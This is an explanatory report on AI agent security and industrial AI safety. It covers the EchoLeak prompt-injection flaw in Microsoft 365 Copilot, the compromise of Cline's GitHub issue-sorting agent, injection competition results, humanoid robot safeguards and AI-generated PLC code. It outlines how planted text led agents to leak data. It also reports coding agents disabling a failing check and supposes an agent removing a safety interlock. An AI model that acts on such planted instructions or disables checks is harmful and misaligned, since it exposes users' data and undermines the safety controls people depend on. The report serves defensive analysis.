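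### EchoLeak and Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant in Outlook, Teams and other office programs. It answers employees' questions by searching the emails and files they can access. In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research team of the security company Aim Security, found a way to make Copilot pass that material to an outsider. The team called the flaw EchoLeak, and it is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software flaws.

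*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attack on Copilot that began when an outsider sent an employee an email that looked like ordinary business correspondence. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it retrieved the email along with internal documents. The model treated part of the email as an instruction and put internal data into a web address in its answer. The program displaying the answer contacted that address automatically, which sent the data to the outsider without the employee clicking on anything.

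Aim Labs found a gap in each of Microsoft's three existing safeguards against this: a classifier that looked for planted instructions, a filter that removed outside links from answers, and a list of websites that the display could contact.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips certain links and images from incoming messages, and Microsoft reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of outside messages. Stripping links and images closes a route by which data could leave, and restricting outside messages keeps the outsider's text away from the model, but neither change enables the model to recognise a planted instruction.

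SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw. The public record, GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), includes the same assessment from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, made three days after the June disclosure. These statements are good evidence but not proof, because the attack gave the employee no sign of a leak and Microsoft is best placed to search for traces.

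Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing data theft in a live product. But EchoLeak was a demonstration, and no company is known to have lost data. Willison (2025) had already seen similar attacks in a dozen products, but those needed the user to click a link.

A year later, Microsoft disclosed another flaw that could let an outsider obtain data from Copilot. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) rates the flaw critical and states that Microsoft had fixed it and nobody had exploited it. The record classifies it as command injection but does not specify whether it involved text planted in a document.

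### Why the weakness persists

Instructions and documents reach the model as one stream of text, so it has to infer who wrote each sentence and whether that person has any authority. The same request to include contract prices in the answer is legitimate if it comes from the employee using the model but an attack if it comes from a supplier. An outsider can also write text that leads the model to infer the wrong author or level of authority.

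Databases once had a similar problem, called SQL injection, in which a customer could type a command into a field meant for a name. Programmers largely solved it by sending commands and data to the database separately. Language models have no equivalent separation. Playtech's *Prompt injection în companie* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre therefore warns against the comparison, which gives companies false confidence in filters.

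Filters can catch stock phrases, but a planted instruction may look like a normal step in the work. In Playtech's hypothetical example, a purchasing agent compares suppliers' bids, and one supplier writes in its bid that a compatibility check requires the company's existing contracts. No single word in that bid is suspicious, but a bidder has no right to decide which contracts the agent opens.

Reddy and Gujral recommend labelling outside text and instructing the model not to follow commands in it. This probably helps, but the instruction is only text, and the model may fail to follow it, as PocketOS's coding agent failed to follow the rules it was given. The label also has to stay with the text. If an employee copies a supplier's document into the company wiki without the label, an agent may later read it as internal guidance.

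### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

A manipulated agent may do little harm if its access and permissions are limited. According to Willison, data theft becomes possible when a system can access private data, is exposed to untrusted text and can send data out. The third condition should also include other actions, such as making payments, because an agent that pays a false invoice causes a loss without disclosing anything.

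| Agent | Private data | Untrusted text | Way to send data or act | Worst likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts invoices into folders | Yes | Yes | Only the choice of folder | An invoice in the wrong folder |
| Summarises public news | No | Yes | Possibly web access | A misleading summary |
| Answers customers' email | Yes | Yes | Yes | Confidential data in a reply |

The rule gives a sensible ranking, but the first two agents are safe only under certain conditions. If the accounting system automatically pays everything in the "approved" folder, the sorting agent can in effect spend money. The news agent can do harm if it runs under an employee's login and can open that person's files. Even its list of search topics may be confidential if the company is planning to buy a competitor.

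The email agent meets all three conditions as part of its job. If it could reply only to the original sender, it could not forward data to a third party, but it could still disclose data to an attacker who wrote the original email.

Deployers can also overlook ways for data to leave the system. Copilot could not send email, so a deployer who looked only at a list of its tools might have concluded that it could not pass data to outsiders. But the data left through the program that displayed the answer.

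### The Cline case in February 2026

Cline makes a coding agent that developers install on their computers. In December 2025, the company set up a separate agent, running on Claude, to sort issues filed on its GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could file an issue, and the agent could run commands on the machine it ran on. Cline's own *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) compares this setup to letting every GitHub user run commands on that machine.

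The agent had few permissions and could not change Cline's code. But it shared temporary storage with the process that published new versions, which gave an intruder an indirect route to the publishing credentials. The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, but Cline did not act until he made the flaw public on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but deleted the wrong token and left an exposed one active.

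On 17 February, somebody used that token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. For about eight hours, anyone who installed it also got OpenClaw, the agent that had deleted a Meta director's email. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads. Fewer people may have been affected, since automated systems also download such packages and one person can download one repeatedly.

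Rizwan implies that the token was stolen through planted instructions. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), an outside reconstruction, is more definite and dates the theft to 27 January. If that date is right, Cline had 26 days after Khan's report to prevent the theft, and removing the agent in February came too late to protect the token. The reconstruction also concludes that the evidence fits a security demonstration better than a malicious campaign. Khan denies testing on Cline's own repository.

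The damage was small. Cline found no malicious code and no theft of user data, and it considers OpenClaw harmless. That is generous, because the users had not agreed to install an agent that can take full control of a computer. An intruder with the same token could have published something much worse.

On paper, the sorting agent had no access to private data, which is one of Willison's three conditions. A deployer therefore has to count the data an agent can reach through shared storage and other systems, as well as the data it can open directly.

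### The Salesloft Drift breach

AI products can also expose business data without prompt injection. In August 2025, intruders took data from many companies that used Drift, an AI chat agent for corporate websites sold by the software firm Salesloft, and they did not have to deceive the agent to do it.

Many of Drift's customers had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records. Each connection used an access token, which let Drift open the records without a person logging in. According to McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, Salesloft confirmed that intruders had been in its development platform between March and June 2025 and had stolen tokens. From 8 to 18 August, the intruders used the tokens to download data from Salesforce. Wiz's *Compromised Salesloft Drift tokens enable data theft across integrations* reports that they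 also got into a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes.

A Google analyst quoted in Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* said more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. One supplier held working tokens for all of them, so the intruders did not need the organisations' passwords or a flaw in Salesforce.

Salesloft's first notice, on 20 August, asked customers to renew the connection but did not mention the token theft, according to Krebs on Security (2025). Google warned of the theft six days later. A customer who read only the first notice would have had little reason to check what had been taken.

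Tokens that expired quickly or gave access to fewer records might have limited this breach, but better filters for planted instructions would not have prevented it. The same theft could have happened through a connected calendar app, but AI agents make such connections more common because they need access to other systems to be useful. *Vercel Customer Data Breach Highlights CX Risks of “Shadow AI” Tools* (Willing, 2026) links another breach, which the cloud company Vercel disclosed in April 2026, to a third-party AI tool.

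### How often defences fail

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people tried to get AI agents to follow planted instructions. They made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, competing for $40,000 in prizes. Across 41 simulated tasks, they planted text in emails, code, web pages and other material. In most tasks, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no hint of it. In one task, the attacker had to get the agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

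The attackers succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3% of attempts. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were not reliably more resistant.

These rates do not predict how often real attacks succeed. Participants could read the conversation leading up to the attack, knew exactly which action to trigger and could try again after seeing the agent's response. Real attackers usually know much less. But the models, all from 2025, faced only one planted text at a time, and most ran with extended reasoning switched off.

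Even the lowest rate, 0.5%, is a problem for a company that receives a lot of email, because a thousand attempts would produce about five successes. Successes in the competition also rose roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

Newer models are still vulnerable to planted instructions. *INFUSE* (October 2026) tested 19 models in 41,824 runs that combined long tasks with such instructions. A substantial share of the attacks worked, and the agents rarely refused explicitly. Filters designed for chatbots did poorly against text planted in an agent's surroundings. Adding stronger warnings to the agent's instructions was the best single defence, but its effect on normal work varied between models.

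Defences outside the model have performed better, though in narrower tests. The developers of Progent, which checks an agent's tool calls against a policy, report that attacks tailored to their system succeeded 0.5% to 4.2% of the time and that the agent remained useful. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that these tests used only GPT-4o, an older model.

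*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a program that checked the model's output before release prevented any leaks in 15,000 automated attacks. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. The strongest of these lasted 247 to 277 rounds, so a company that stopped testing after 100 would have seen no failures from them. However, the attacks were sent directly to the model, not planted in documents. An output check also works best for a fixed secret such as a password, because the program can search for the exact text. A paraphrased contract is harder to recognise, and EchoLeak got past a simpler output filter.

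### What it costs to remove one condition

Nobody seems to have published a figure for how much less useful Copilot becomes without outside email. Reddy and Gujral say only that it may miss relevant information. The loss probably depends on the job. An engineer who asks about internal designs may hardly notice, while a buyer who asks what a supplier said about a delivery date would get no answer.

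Removing private data would similarly limit the email agent, which could still explain the returns policy but not tell customers where their parcels are. A company could instead give the agent access only to the record for the sender's verified address. This would preserve most of its usefulness and limit a successful attack to data the sender is already entitled to see.

The other option is to let the agent write drafts and have a person send them. If a company gets 300 emails a day and each draft takes 20 seconds to check, checking takes 100 minutes a day. Writing the replies by hand at five minutes each would take 25 hours, so the company still saves most of that time. The check protects the company much less if the person approves drafts without reading them.

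Some developers design their tools to ask users for confirmation only before risky actions. ITmedia's *ChatGPTやClaudeが知らぬ間に操られる「間接的プロンプトインジェクション」の脅威* reports that OpenAI added a warning that appears when ChatGPT tries to open an unverified web address, and that the code editor VS Code asks before fetching an unknown one. This interrupts people less often, but they must judge an unfamiliar address in the middle of other work.

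Cline removed its issue-sorting agent altogether, the option that gives up the most functionality. Any replacement will have read-only access and will not run commands. That restriction may limit issue sorting very little, because an agent can suggest a label without controlling the machine it runs on.

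## AI-driven robots on the factory floor

The agents described so far could delete or leak data or spend money, but an AI system that controls a robot can also injure people. Companies have published little about how such robots behave in real factories, and one of the fuller accounts comes from a robot maker.

### Figure's humanoid robot at BMW

Figure AI is a US start-up that makes humanoid robots, which walk on two legs and have two arms. BMW Group first tried Figure 02, the start-up's second model, for several weeks at its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. According to Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, a later deployment there lasted 11 months. The robot took sheet-metal parts from racks and bins and placed three at a time on a fixture, where conventional robots welded them. It worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday and loaded more than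 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours.

Those parts make 30,000 loads of three, which fits the company's claim that the robot contributed to more than 30,000 cars. The job required one load every 84 seconds. At that pace, 30,000 loads would take 700 hours, but the robot took about 1,250 hours, an average of about 150 seconds per load. It may have spent the extra time waiting for the line, running tests or working too slowly, but Figure AI doesn't say which.

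The company also gives its targets but not its results. It wanted the robot to place all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles, with no human interventions during a shift. A ten-hour shift fits about 430 cycles, so a robot that just met the accuracy target could still misplace parts in four cycles per shift. It would have to correct those mistakes itself to meet the target of no interventions.

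Figure AI names the forearm as the part that failed most often. It does not describe the safeguards around the robot or say how much of the robot's control was learned. Ulrich Wieland, a BMW vice president, calls the pilot a success in Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Retooling & Maintenance at BMW* and says the plant will use the next model, Figure 03, to sort parts for the line.

### The lawsuit by Figure's former head of product safety

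On 21 November 2025, Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in the federal court for the Northern District of California. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), he claims that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with its executives.

Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* summarises Gruendel's main allegations. Gruendel says he warned Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, and its chief engineer, Kyle Edelberg, that the robots could fracture a human skull. He says a malfunctioning robot had already cut a quarter-inch-deep gash into a steel refrigerator door. He also alleges that, in the same month it closed a large funding round, Figure "gutted" a safety plan he had presented to prospective investors.

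Mike Kalil's *'Skull-Cracking Force'*, a blog post and therefore a weaker source, lists further claims from the complaint, including that a robot came within two feet of kicking someone in the head, that employees stood near robots without barriers or reliable emergency stops, and that a decision was made to drop the certification of an emergency stop.

Figure says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance. It calls his allegations falsehoods and says it will discredit them in court. No ruling, settlement or trial date appears to have been reported by early October 2026, so the claims should be treated as unproven.

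A verdict might not settle how dangerous the robots are, because a whistleblower case can depend largely on why the employer dismissed the employee. The claim about skulls is also less unusual than it sounds, since many ordinary industrial robots could kill a person and factories fence them off for that reason. If the allegations are true, the missing barriers and uncertified emergency stop would worry a deployer more than the robot's strength.

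### Why nobody can check a learned controller move by move

An engineer programs a conventional welding robot with a fixed sequence of positions and speeds, which the arm repeats thousands of times. The engineer can watch the whole sequence before production starts.

A learned controller is a neural network that receives camera images and the positions of the robot's joints and produces the next movement, many times a second. Developers train it on examples, such as recordings of people steering the robot through a task, or by trial and error in a simulation. Nobody writes down the path in advance. If a part lies at an angle, the robot reaches for it differently. Companies would want such a controller for this flexibility. But a reflection on the metal or a worker's sleeve in the bin might also change the movement, and an engineer cannot find out how by inspecting the network.

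Testing a robot in every situation would take too long. If ten things can vary, such as the lighting and the angle of each part, and each has ten possible values, there are ten billion combinations. At 84 seconds each, one robot would need more than 26,000 years to try them all. A simulation is faster, but it includes only the situations that somebody thought of.

Accident-free hours are weak evidence too. A common statistical rule is that *N* hours without a dangerous failure give 95% confidence only that the rate is below 3/*N* per hour. Even if Figure 02 had no such failure in its 1,250 hours, that would only show a rate below about one in 420 hours. The highest level of ISO 13849-1, an international standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, requires fewer than one dangerous failure in ten million hours. Showing this by observation alone would take 30 million hours without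 such a failure.

Many conventional robots also use a camera to locate parts and adjust their path, but only within limits that an engineer has written into the program.

### A safety function outside the controller

Engineers usually protect people with a separate system, much simpler than the robot's learned controller, rather than try to prove that the controller is safe. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) divides this system into detection, evaluation and reaction. A light curtain, a row of light beams across an opening, detects that someone has stepped through. A safety controller with a fixed program evaluates the signal. It then opens two heavy switches, either of which cuts the power to the motors.

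None of this depends on the learned controller. If the controller moves the arm towards a person in the opening, the switches still cut the power.

This system is simple enough for engineers to calculate how often it will fail. They start with failure data for each component, then account for duplicated parts and self-checks that catch at least 99% of dangerous faults. In a reference design by Siemens, the detection and evaluation parts together would fail dangerously about once in 170 million hours. Ding and colleagues work for Siemens, which sells this equipment, but the method comes from published standards. The figure applies only if the equipment is installed correctly and nobody bypasses it.

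Like a restricted token, a safety function covers only the route it is placed on. In the cell that Ding and colleagues built, a conveyor blocks most sides and a light curtain guards the open one, so a person who climbs over the conveyor would not trigger the light curtain.

The robot in that cell also has its own laser sensor and stops when it detects an obstacle. Ding and colleagues leave this feature out of their safety argument because they have not established that it is independent of the controller or how reliable it is. They also require a person to reset the system after every stop, so the robot cannot restart by itself.

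### How far away a person must be

Some cells have no fence and instead use a laser scanner to monitor the floor around the robot, a method called speed and separation monitoring. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells in which the scanner covers two fields. The robot slows down in proportion to the distance as a person walks through the outer field, and stops when the person enters the inner one. If the inner field ended 1.1 metres from the robot and the outer one 2.1 metres away, the robot would run at half speed with a person at 1.6 metres.

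The inner field has to be large enough for the robot to stop before the person reaches it. With constant speeds, the minimum distance is

*S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r·T_r + B + C*

where *v_h* is the speed of the person, *v_r* the speed of the robot towards the person, *T_r* the time the system takes to react, *T_s* the time the robot then takes to stop, *B* the distance it travels while braking, and *C* an allowance for measurement errors and for how far a hand can reach into the field before the scanner detects it.

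Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards a robot moving at 1.0 metre per second. The robot takes 0.3 seconds to stop and travels 0.15 metres while braking. The allowance is 0.2 metres. The table shows the result for two reaction times.

| Part of the distance | Reaction time 0.1 s | Reaction time 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Person walking, *v_h(T_r + T_s)* | 0.64 m | 1.28 m |
| Robot moving before it brakes, *v_r·T_r* | 0.10 m | 0.50 m |
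| Robot braking, *B* | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Allowance, *C* | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| **Total** | **1.09 m** | **2.13 m** |

The formula matches the one in ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share space with people. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) lists the same terms, except that it splits *C* into the reach of the hand and two margins for uncertainty about the positions of the person and the robot. The current robot standard, ISO 10218-2:2025, has a mandatory annex on this distance.

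The person and the robot both keep moving until the brakes engage, so in this example every extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 26 centimetres to the distance needed between them. A company that replaced the scanner with a slower AI camera system would need a much larger field, and factory floor space is expensive. Around a single point, increasing the radius from 1.09 to 2.13 metres nearly quadruples the area.

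The calculated distance is safe only if its assumptions hold. The learned controller must not be able to exceed the robot speed used in the calculation, so a separate safety function has to monitor the speed and stop the robot if it goes too fast. A heavier part can also lengthen the stopping time. The person's assumed speed is a matter of judgment. *Distributed Virtual Model Control* assumes 0.8 metres per second because of its small workspace. Using that speed in the example above would shorten the distance by 32 centimetres, but a person who walked in at normal speed could then reach the robot before it stopped.

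Cautious assumptions reduce production time. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, note that the usual method causes unnecessary stops because it assumes that people move at a constant speed. They instead use a person's acceleration to predict the smallest distance that would remain during a worst-case stop. Another approach, in *Data-Driven Configuration*, is to track where people stand in a cell and redraw the fields to match. That could save space, but a map of where people usually stand does little to predict when a worker will run in after a dropped tool, and the minimum distance has to hold then too.

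### Why a balancing robot needs its power

Cutting the power stops most machines safely. A robot arm bolted to the floor, for example, brakes and stays where it is. But a walking humanoid falls over, possibly onto the person who triggered the stop. Ding and colleagues call this the "fail-passive gap". To stop safely, a humanoid must stand still and keep its balance, which requires power, working sensors and a working controller.

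A walking robot's safety function is not fully separate from its controller. An independent system can detect a person and send the stop command, but the robot's own balance controller has to carry it out. If that controller has failed, the command may have no effect. Stopping is especially difficult mid-step, when the robot has only one foot on the ground.

Ding and colleagues built a test cell to find out how much of a humanoid robot's safety existing methods can assess. A Unitree G1, a small humanoid, picked up one-inch cubes in a space of 3 by 1.5 metres. When someone crossed the light curtain or pressed the emergency stop, the safety controller sent a stop command by radio. The robot was meant to come to a balanced standstill when it received the command or lost the radio signal. The researchers could assess the system up to the point where the command left the safety controller, but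 they could not certify the rest, because the computer on the robot was not built for safety functions and nobody has established how often the balance controller fails.

A person walking at 1.6 metres per second would cross the shorter side of that cell in less than a second, which leaves little time for a robot to stop. If a humanoid needed one second to stop instead of 0.3 seconds, the distance in the example above would grow from 1.09 to 2.21 metres, even with the same braking distance. A robot 1.7 metres tall that fell towards the person could add most of that distance again.

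Another group, which Ding and colleagues cite, trained a neural network to predict whether a humanoid can still stop safely and to intervene before it loses that ability. This may prevent many falls, but the network is another learned system that outputs a probability, so it is hard to certify for the same reasons as the controller. For now, the dependable solution is to keep people out of the area where the robot could fall. A company then loses part of the benefit of a humanoid, which is supposed to work in spaces designed for people.

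### What the robot standards cover

The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. Part 1 is mostly for companies that make robots, and Part 2 is mostly for those that build them into a working cell. New editions of both parts replaced the 2011 editions in 2025. The new Part 2 includes most of ISO/TS 15066 and, according to its foreword, adds cybersecurity requirements (ISO, 2025).

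Part 2 also avoids the term "collaborative robot". It uses "collaborative" only for an application, meaning the robot together with its tool, its task and the part it holds. This makes sense because an arm that is harmless carrying a foam block can cut someone when it carries sheet metal. A deployer should be wary of a supplier who describes a robot as safe around people without asking what it will carry.

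IBF Solutions, a consultancy, explains that Part 1 now divides robots into two classes. Very weak robots that pose no significant hazard can have less reliable safety controls, while nearly all others must meet stricter requirements. A humanoid that handles car parts would presumably fall into the stricter class.

Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, point out that manufacturers must now also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. The new edition of the robot safety standard covers software and networks in much more detail than the old one and defines 81 terms, up from 38. But Part 2 does not cover the hazards of a robot moving on a mobile platform, and neither part covers balance.

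The other standards leave the same gap. BSI, the British standards body, says in a proposal for a new standard that the existing standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots and that the one for service robots doesn't apply to industry. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to cover robots that could become unstable without power, whether they have legs or wheels. In June 2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft, so national bodies were still commenting on the text. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in developing the standard, says that work began in July 2025 on a three-year schedule, which would put publication in mid-2028. A second part, on integrating such robots into a workplace, will come separately.

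Until then, a company that wants to use humanoids has to build its own safety case from standards written for other machines, as Ding and colleagues did. It can do this well, but buyers have no agreed benchmark for comparing humanoids and have to rely heavily on the manufacturer's own safety staff, so Gruendel's allegations matter beyond his own job.

### The EU Machinery Regulation and its 2026 amendment

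Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. In the European Union, the law for robots is the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, which also applies in Northern Ireland. According to the Northern Ireland Assembly, it applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. The regulation requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and whose behaviour can evolve.

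Robots with AI were also due to come under the EU AI Act's technical requirements, so manufacturers faced two overlapping sets of rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, removes most of that overlap. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems will no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, says the Machinery Regulation is now the primary framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine.

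For up to 18 months, new robots will have to comply with the Machinery Regulation but not yet with the additional AI requirements. The same amendment also sets August 2028 as the start date for AI requirements in other regulated products, so the move to the Machinery Regulation did not cause this delay. The Commission has not yet written the requirements for machinery, but they must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, human oversight and the reporting of serious incidents.

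One way AI in a machine can be classed as high-risk is by being a "safety component", so a lot will depend on what that term covers. The amended definition includes components intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and components whose failure endangers them. An AI camera that detects people and stops the robot clearly qualifies. A learned controller that only moves parts has no safety purpose, and the amendment's introduction says that a system intended solely for automation or better performance performs no safety function.

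The second half of the definition could still cover that controller. If the robot works behind a fence and has an independent safety function, its manufacturer can argue that a wrong movement endangers nobody, although a smashed fixture might count as danger to property. This is much harder to argue for a humanoid, which could fall on people nearby if its controller failed. Manufacturers therefore seem to have both a legal and a technical reason to keep the safety function separate, but courts and regulators have not yet interpreted the new wording.

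### What injury data show

Robots injured workers long before machine learning was used to control the machines. Layne, a researcher at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, counted 41 robot-related deaths at work in the United States from 1992 to 2017. In most of them, a stationary robot struck the worker, often during maintenance. Sanders, Şener and Chen later searched the severe injury reports that US employers filed from 2015 to 2022 and found 77 robot accidents, many of which led to amputated fingers or broken bones.

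Both studies distinguish stationary robots from mobile ones, but neither separates robots with learned control from those running fixed programs. Both also end before Figure 02 arrived at BMW. They therefore cannot show whether AI-driven robots are more or less dangerous than conventional ones. That would require injury reports that record how the robot was controlled, and the hours each kind of robot worked. Figure AI has published the hours for one deployment but no injury figures.

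The deaths during maintenance are still relevant to robots with learned controllers. A technician who repairs a robot often has to work inside the area that the scanner or fence normally protects, sometimes with some of the safeguards switched off. Disconnecting the power before anyone goes in is more important with a learned controller, because the technician can't know which movement comes next, as they could with a fixed program. A balancing robot needs a stand or a hoist to hold it up before the power is disconnected.

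## AI advice and control in industrial plants

A robot's controller moves one machine, whereas the control system of a chemical plant or waterworks has to keep many temperatures, pressures and tank levels within limits. Programmable logic controllers (PLCs) do much of this work. They are industrial computers that repeatedly read sensors and operate valves, pumps and motors. Operators choose the controllers' set points, which are target values such as 80°C in a reactor. An AI agent could advise the operator, write the program that a PLC runs, or change the set points itself.

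### The joint guidance of December 2025

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives voluntary advice to operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it with eight other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. A factory with similar equipment can use most of the advice.

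The agencies set out four principles:

1. Understand AI. Staff should know how it can fail and how to check its output.
2. Consider whether the plant needs it. An established method may do the job with less complexity, and NSA (2025), the US signals intelligence agency, advises using AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks.
3. Establish governance. The company assigns responsibilities, tests the AI away from the live plant, and decides in advance how poor its results must be before the plant returns to its ordinary controls.
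4. Build in oversight and fail-safes. The company logs what goes into and comes out of the AI, involves people in critical decisions, and makes sure the plant can run without it.

They also name specific risks, such as model drift, in which a model becomes less accurate as conditions move away from its training data. For example, a model that predicts pump failures from vibration may get worse when the plant starts pumping a thicker liquid, even though nobody has changed the model.

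Attackers could manipulate an AI system into bypassing safety measures, for instance through prompt injection. An agent might also bypass them without an attacker. Al Hasan and Biswas found coding agents that disabled a check because it kept failing. Similarly, an agent assigned to keep a production line running could remove an interlock (a control that stops equipment when a condition isn't met) because the interlock keeps stopping the line.

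Operators who rely on AI may lose the skill to run the plant by hand, and may miss dangers that the AI misses. A reliable system makes this worse, because operators get less practice. The agencies suggest training staff to compare the AI's output with other sensors and with what they can see, hear and feel.

False alarms distract operators and can lead to unnecessary shutdowns. Even an AI system that wrongly raises an alarm for only one in 1,000 normal readings can produce mostly false alarms. If it checks 1,000 readings a day and a real fault occurs every 100 days, it raises about 100 false alarms for each real alarm, which operators may then dismiss.

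The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because the models can invent plausible data. This advice is sound, but it doesn't define what counts as a safety decision. For example, lowering the level in a tank may usually be routine but become dangerous when the tank is leaking.

### Where AI belongs in the plant network

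The agencies use the Purdue model, a common way of dividing an industrial network into layers.

| Level | What it contains | Examples of AI use in the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and motors | Supplying data for models |
| 1 | PLCs and other local controllers | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies |
| 2 | Operators' screens and control of one line or process | Early warning of equipment faults |
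| 3 | Systems for the whole site | Predicting maintenance needs, advising operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Agents and language models that analyse data and improve workflows |

According to CISA, predictive models are typically used at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, where the language models may work on data exported from the plant. The agencies prefer designs in which the plant sends data out and the AI system has no permanent connection back in. A language model that receives only a copy of the data cannot open a valve, though it can still write a misleading report. An agent that changes set points needs a connection into the plant, which an intruder who takes over the agent can also use.

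The table describes typical uses and does not ban language models from the lower levels. Researchers have already connected them there.

### Three levels of autonomy

Suppose a reactor is slowly overheating. An advisory agent could tell the operator that a cooling valve seems to be stuck. A more autonomous agent could write a new control program for an engineer to install, and an even more autonomous one could lower the heating set point itself.

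CISA recommends that plants handle advice from AI through their existing process for approving changes. CISA and its partner agencies urge caution with AI that controls equipment directly, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. Where AI updates control programs, they want points where a person can intervene.

Control code needs particular care because it keeps running after the agent has finished. But an engineer can test the code before installing it, whereas a new set point affects the live process straight away.

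### Testing an agent's advice

In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) tested agents on nine tasks taken from the records of a plant at the Korea Institute of Energy Research. The plant dries air to the standard of an industrial dry room. Five tasks required the agent to interpret the plant's display, and the other four required it to diagnose a past incident. In each task, the agent could easily make a plausible mistake. In one, two unscheduled stops looked like a fault, but the equipment's automatic control had caused them.

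Four language models avoided the most plausible mistake in 60.5% of trials when they had the names and units of the measurements. A written description of the plant, including lessons from past incidents, raised this rate to 80.2%, mostly through gains on tasks whose answers were in the description. The models still made the most plausible mistake in about one trial in five, and an operator who is losing skill would have difficulty catching such errors.

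The agents also rarely looked for information. In one set of 80 diagnosis trials, they had a tool for searching the plant's operating journal but used it in only four. A plant that wants an agent to consider past incidents should therefore put the lessons from them directly into the agent's instructions.

### Testing control code

In *PLCWorld*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had six language models write PLC programs for 100 tasks with simulated equipment, such as moving a part from a conveyor to a machine. They ran each program under several conditions, for example with a faster or slower gripper, which gave 473 test cases. A case counted as a success only if the equipment and the part ended up in the required state in time. They counted safety violations separately.

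OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 84% of the easy cases, which involved a single function, and 84% of the medium cases, but in 25% of the hard cases, where independent jobs had to share equipment. Its programs also broke a safety rule in 65% of the hard cases that involved positioning equipment and 32% of those that involved handling parts. These violations included making prohibited movements and operating equipment without the required interlock.

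A typical error is using a fixed wait where the program should check a sensor. In Kim and colleagues' example, the program signals a gripper to close, waits and then raises the lift. If the gripper closes more slowly than usual, the lift goes up without the part. The commands are in the right order, so an engineer who reads the code or tests it once at normal speed may find nothing wrong.

Kim and colleagues adapted four published methods that combine code generation with automatic checks, and none was consistently better than asking GPT-5.5 directly. In one case, the program would not release a part until a sensor confirmed that the next device had received it, but the device could receive the part only after its release. The automatically generated checks contained the same error, so the program passed them and then waited forever. A second AI reviewer that relies on the same outdated wiki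 page as the first AI can miss errors for a similar reason.

Timing also matters within each scan of a PLC, when it reads its inputs, runs the program and updates its outputs. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, compared generated programs with reference programs after every scan. Across 301 tasks, eight models and four ways of generating code, 84% of the programs compiled (the software accepted them as valid code), but only 72% behaved correctly.

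Chen and colleagues calculated that checking only the final outputs would have missed the errors in 98 of 157 of the failed programs, because the outputs were wrong for a while and then correct again. In one program, they were wrong for two scans until a reset hid the mistake. Such a brief error might matter more if the output controls a press than if it controls a lamp.

Both studies used simulations, and Kim and colleagues did not compare their simulated equipment with real machines. The models in their main comparison had one attempt to write the code, with no tools and no chance to revise it. An agent that can run and correct its program would probably do better. Chen and colleagues found that generating several programs, repairing the ones that didn't compile and using tests to choose among them raised the success rate from 75% to 83%.

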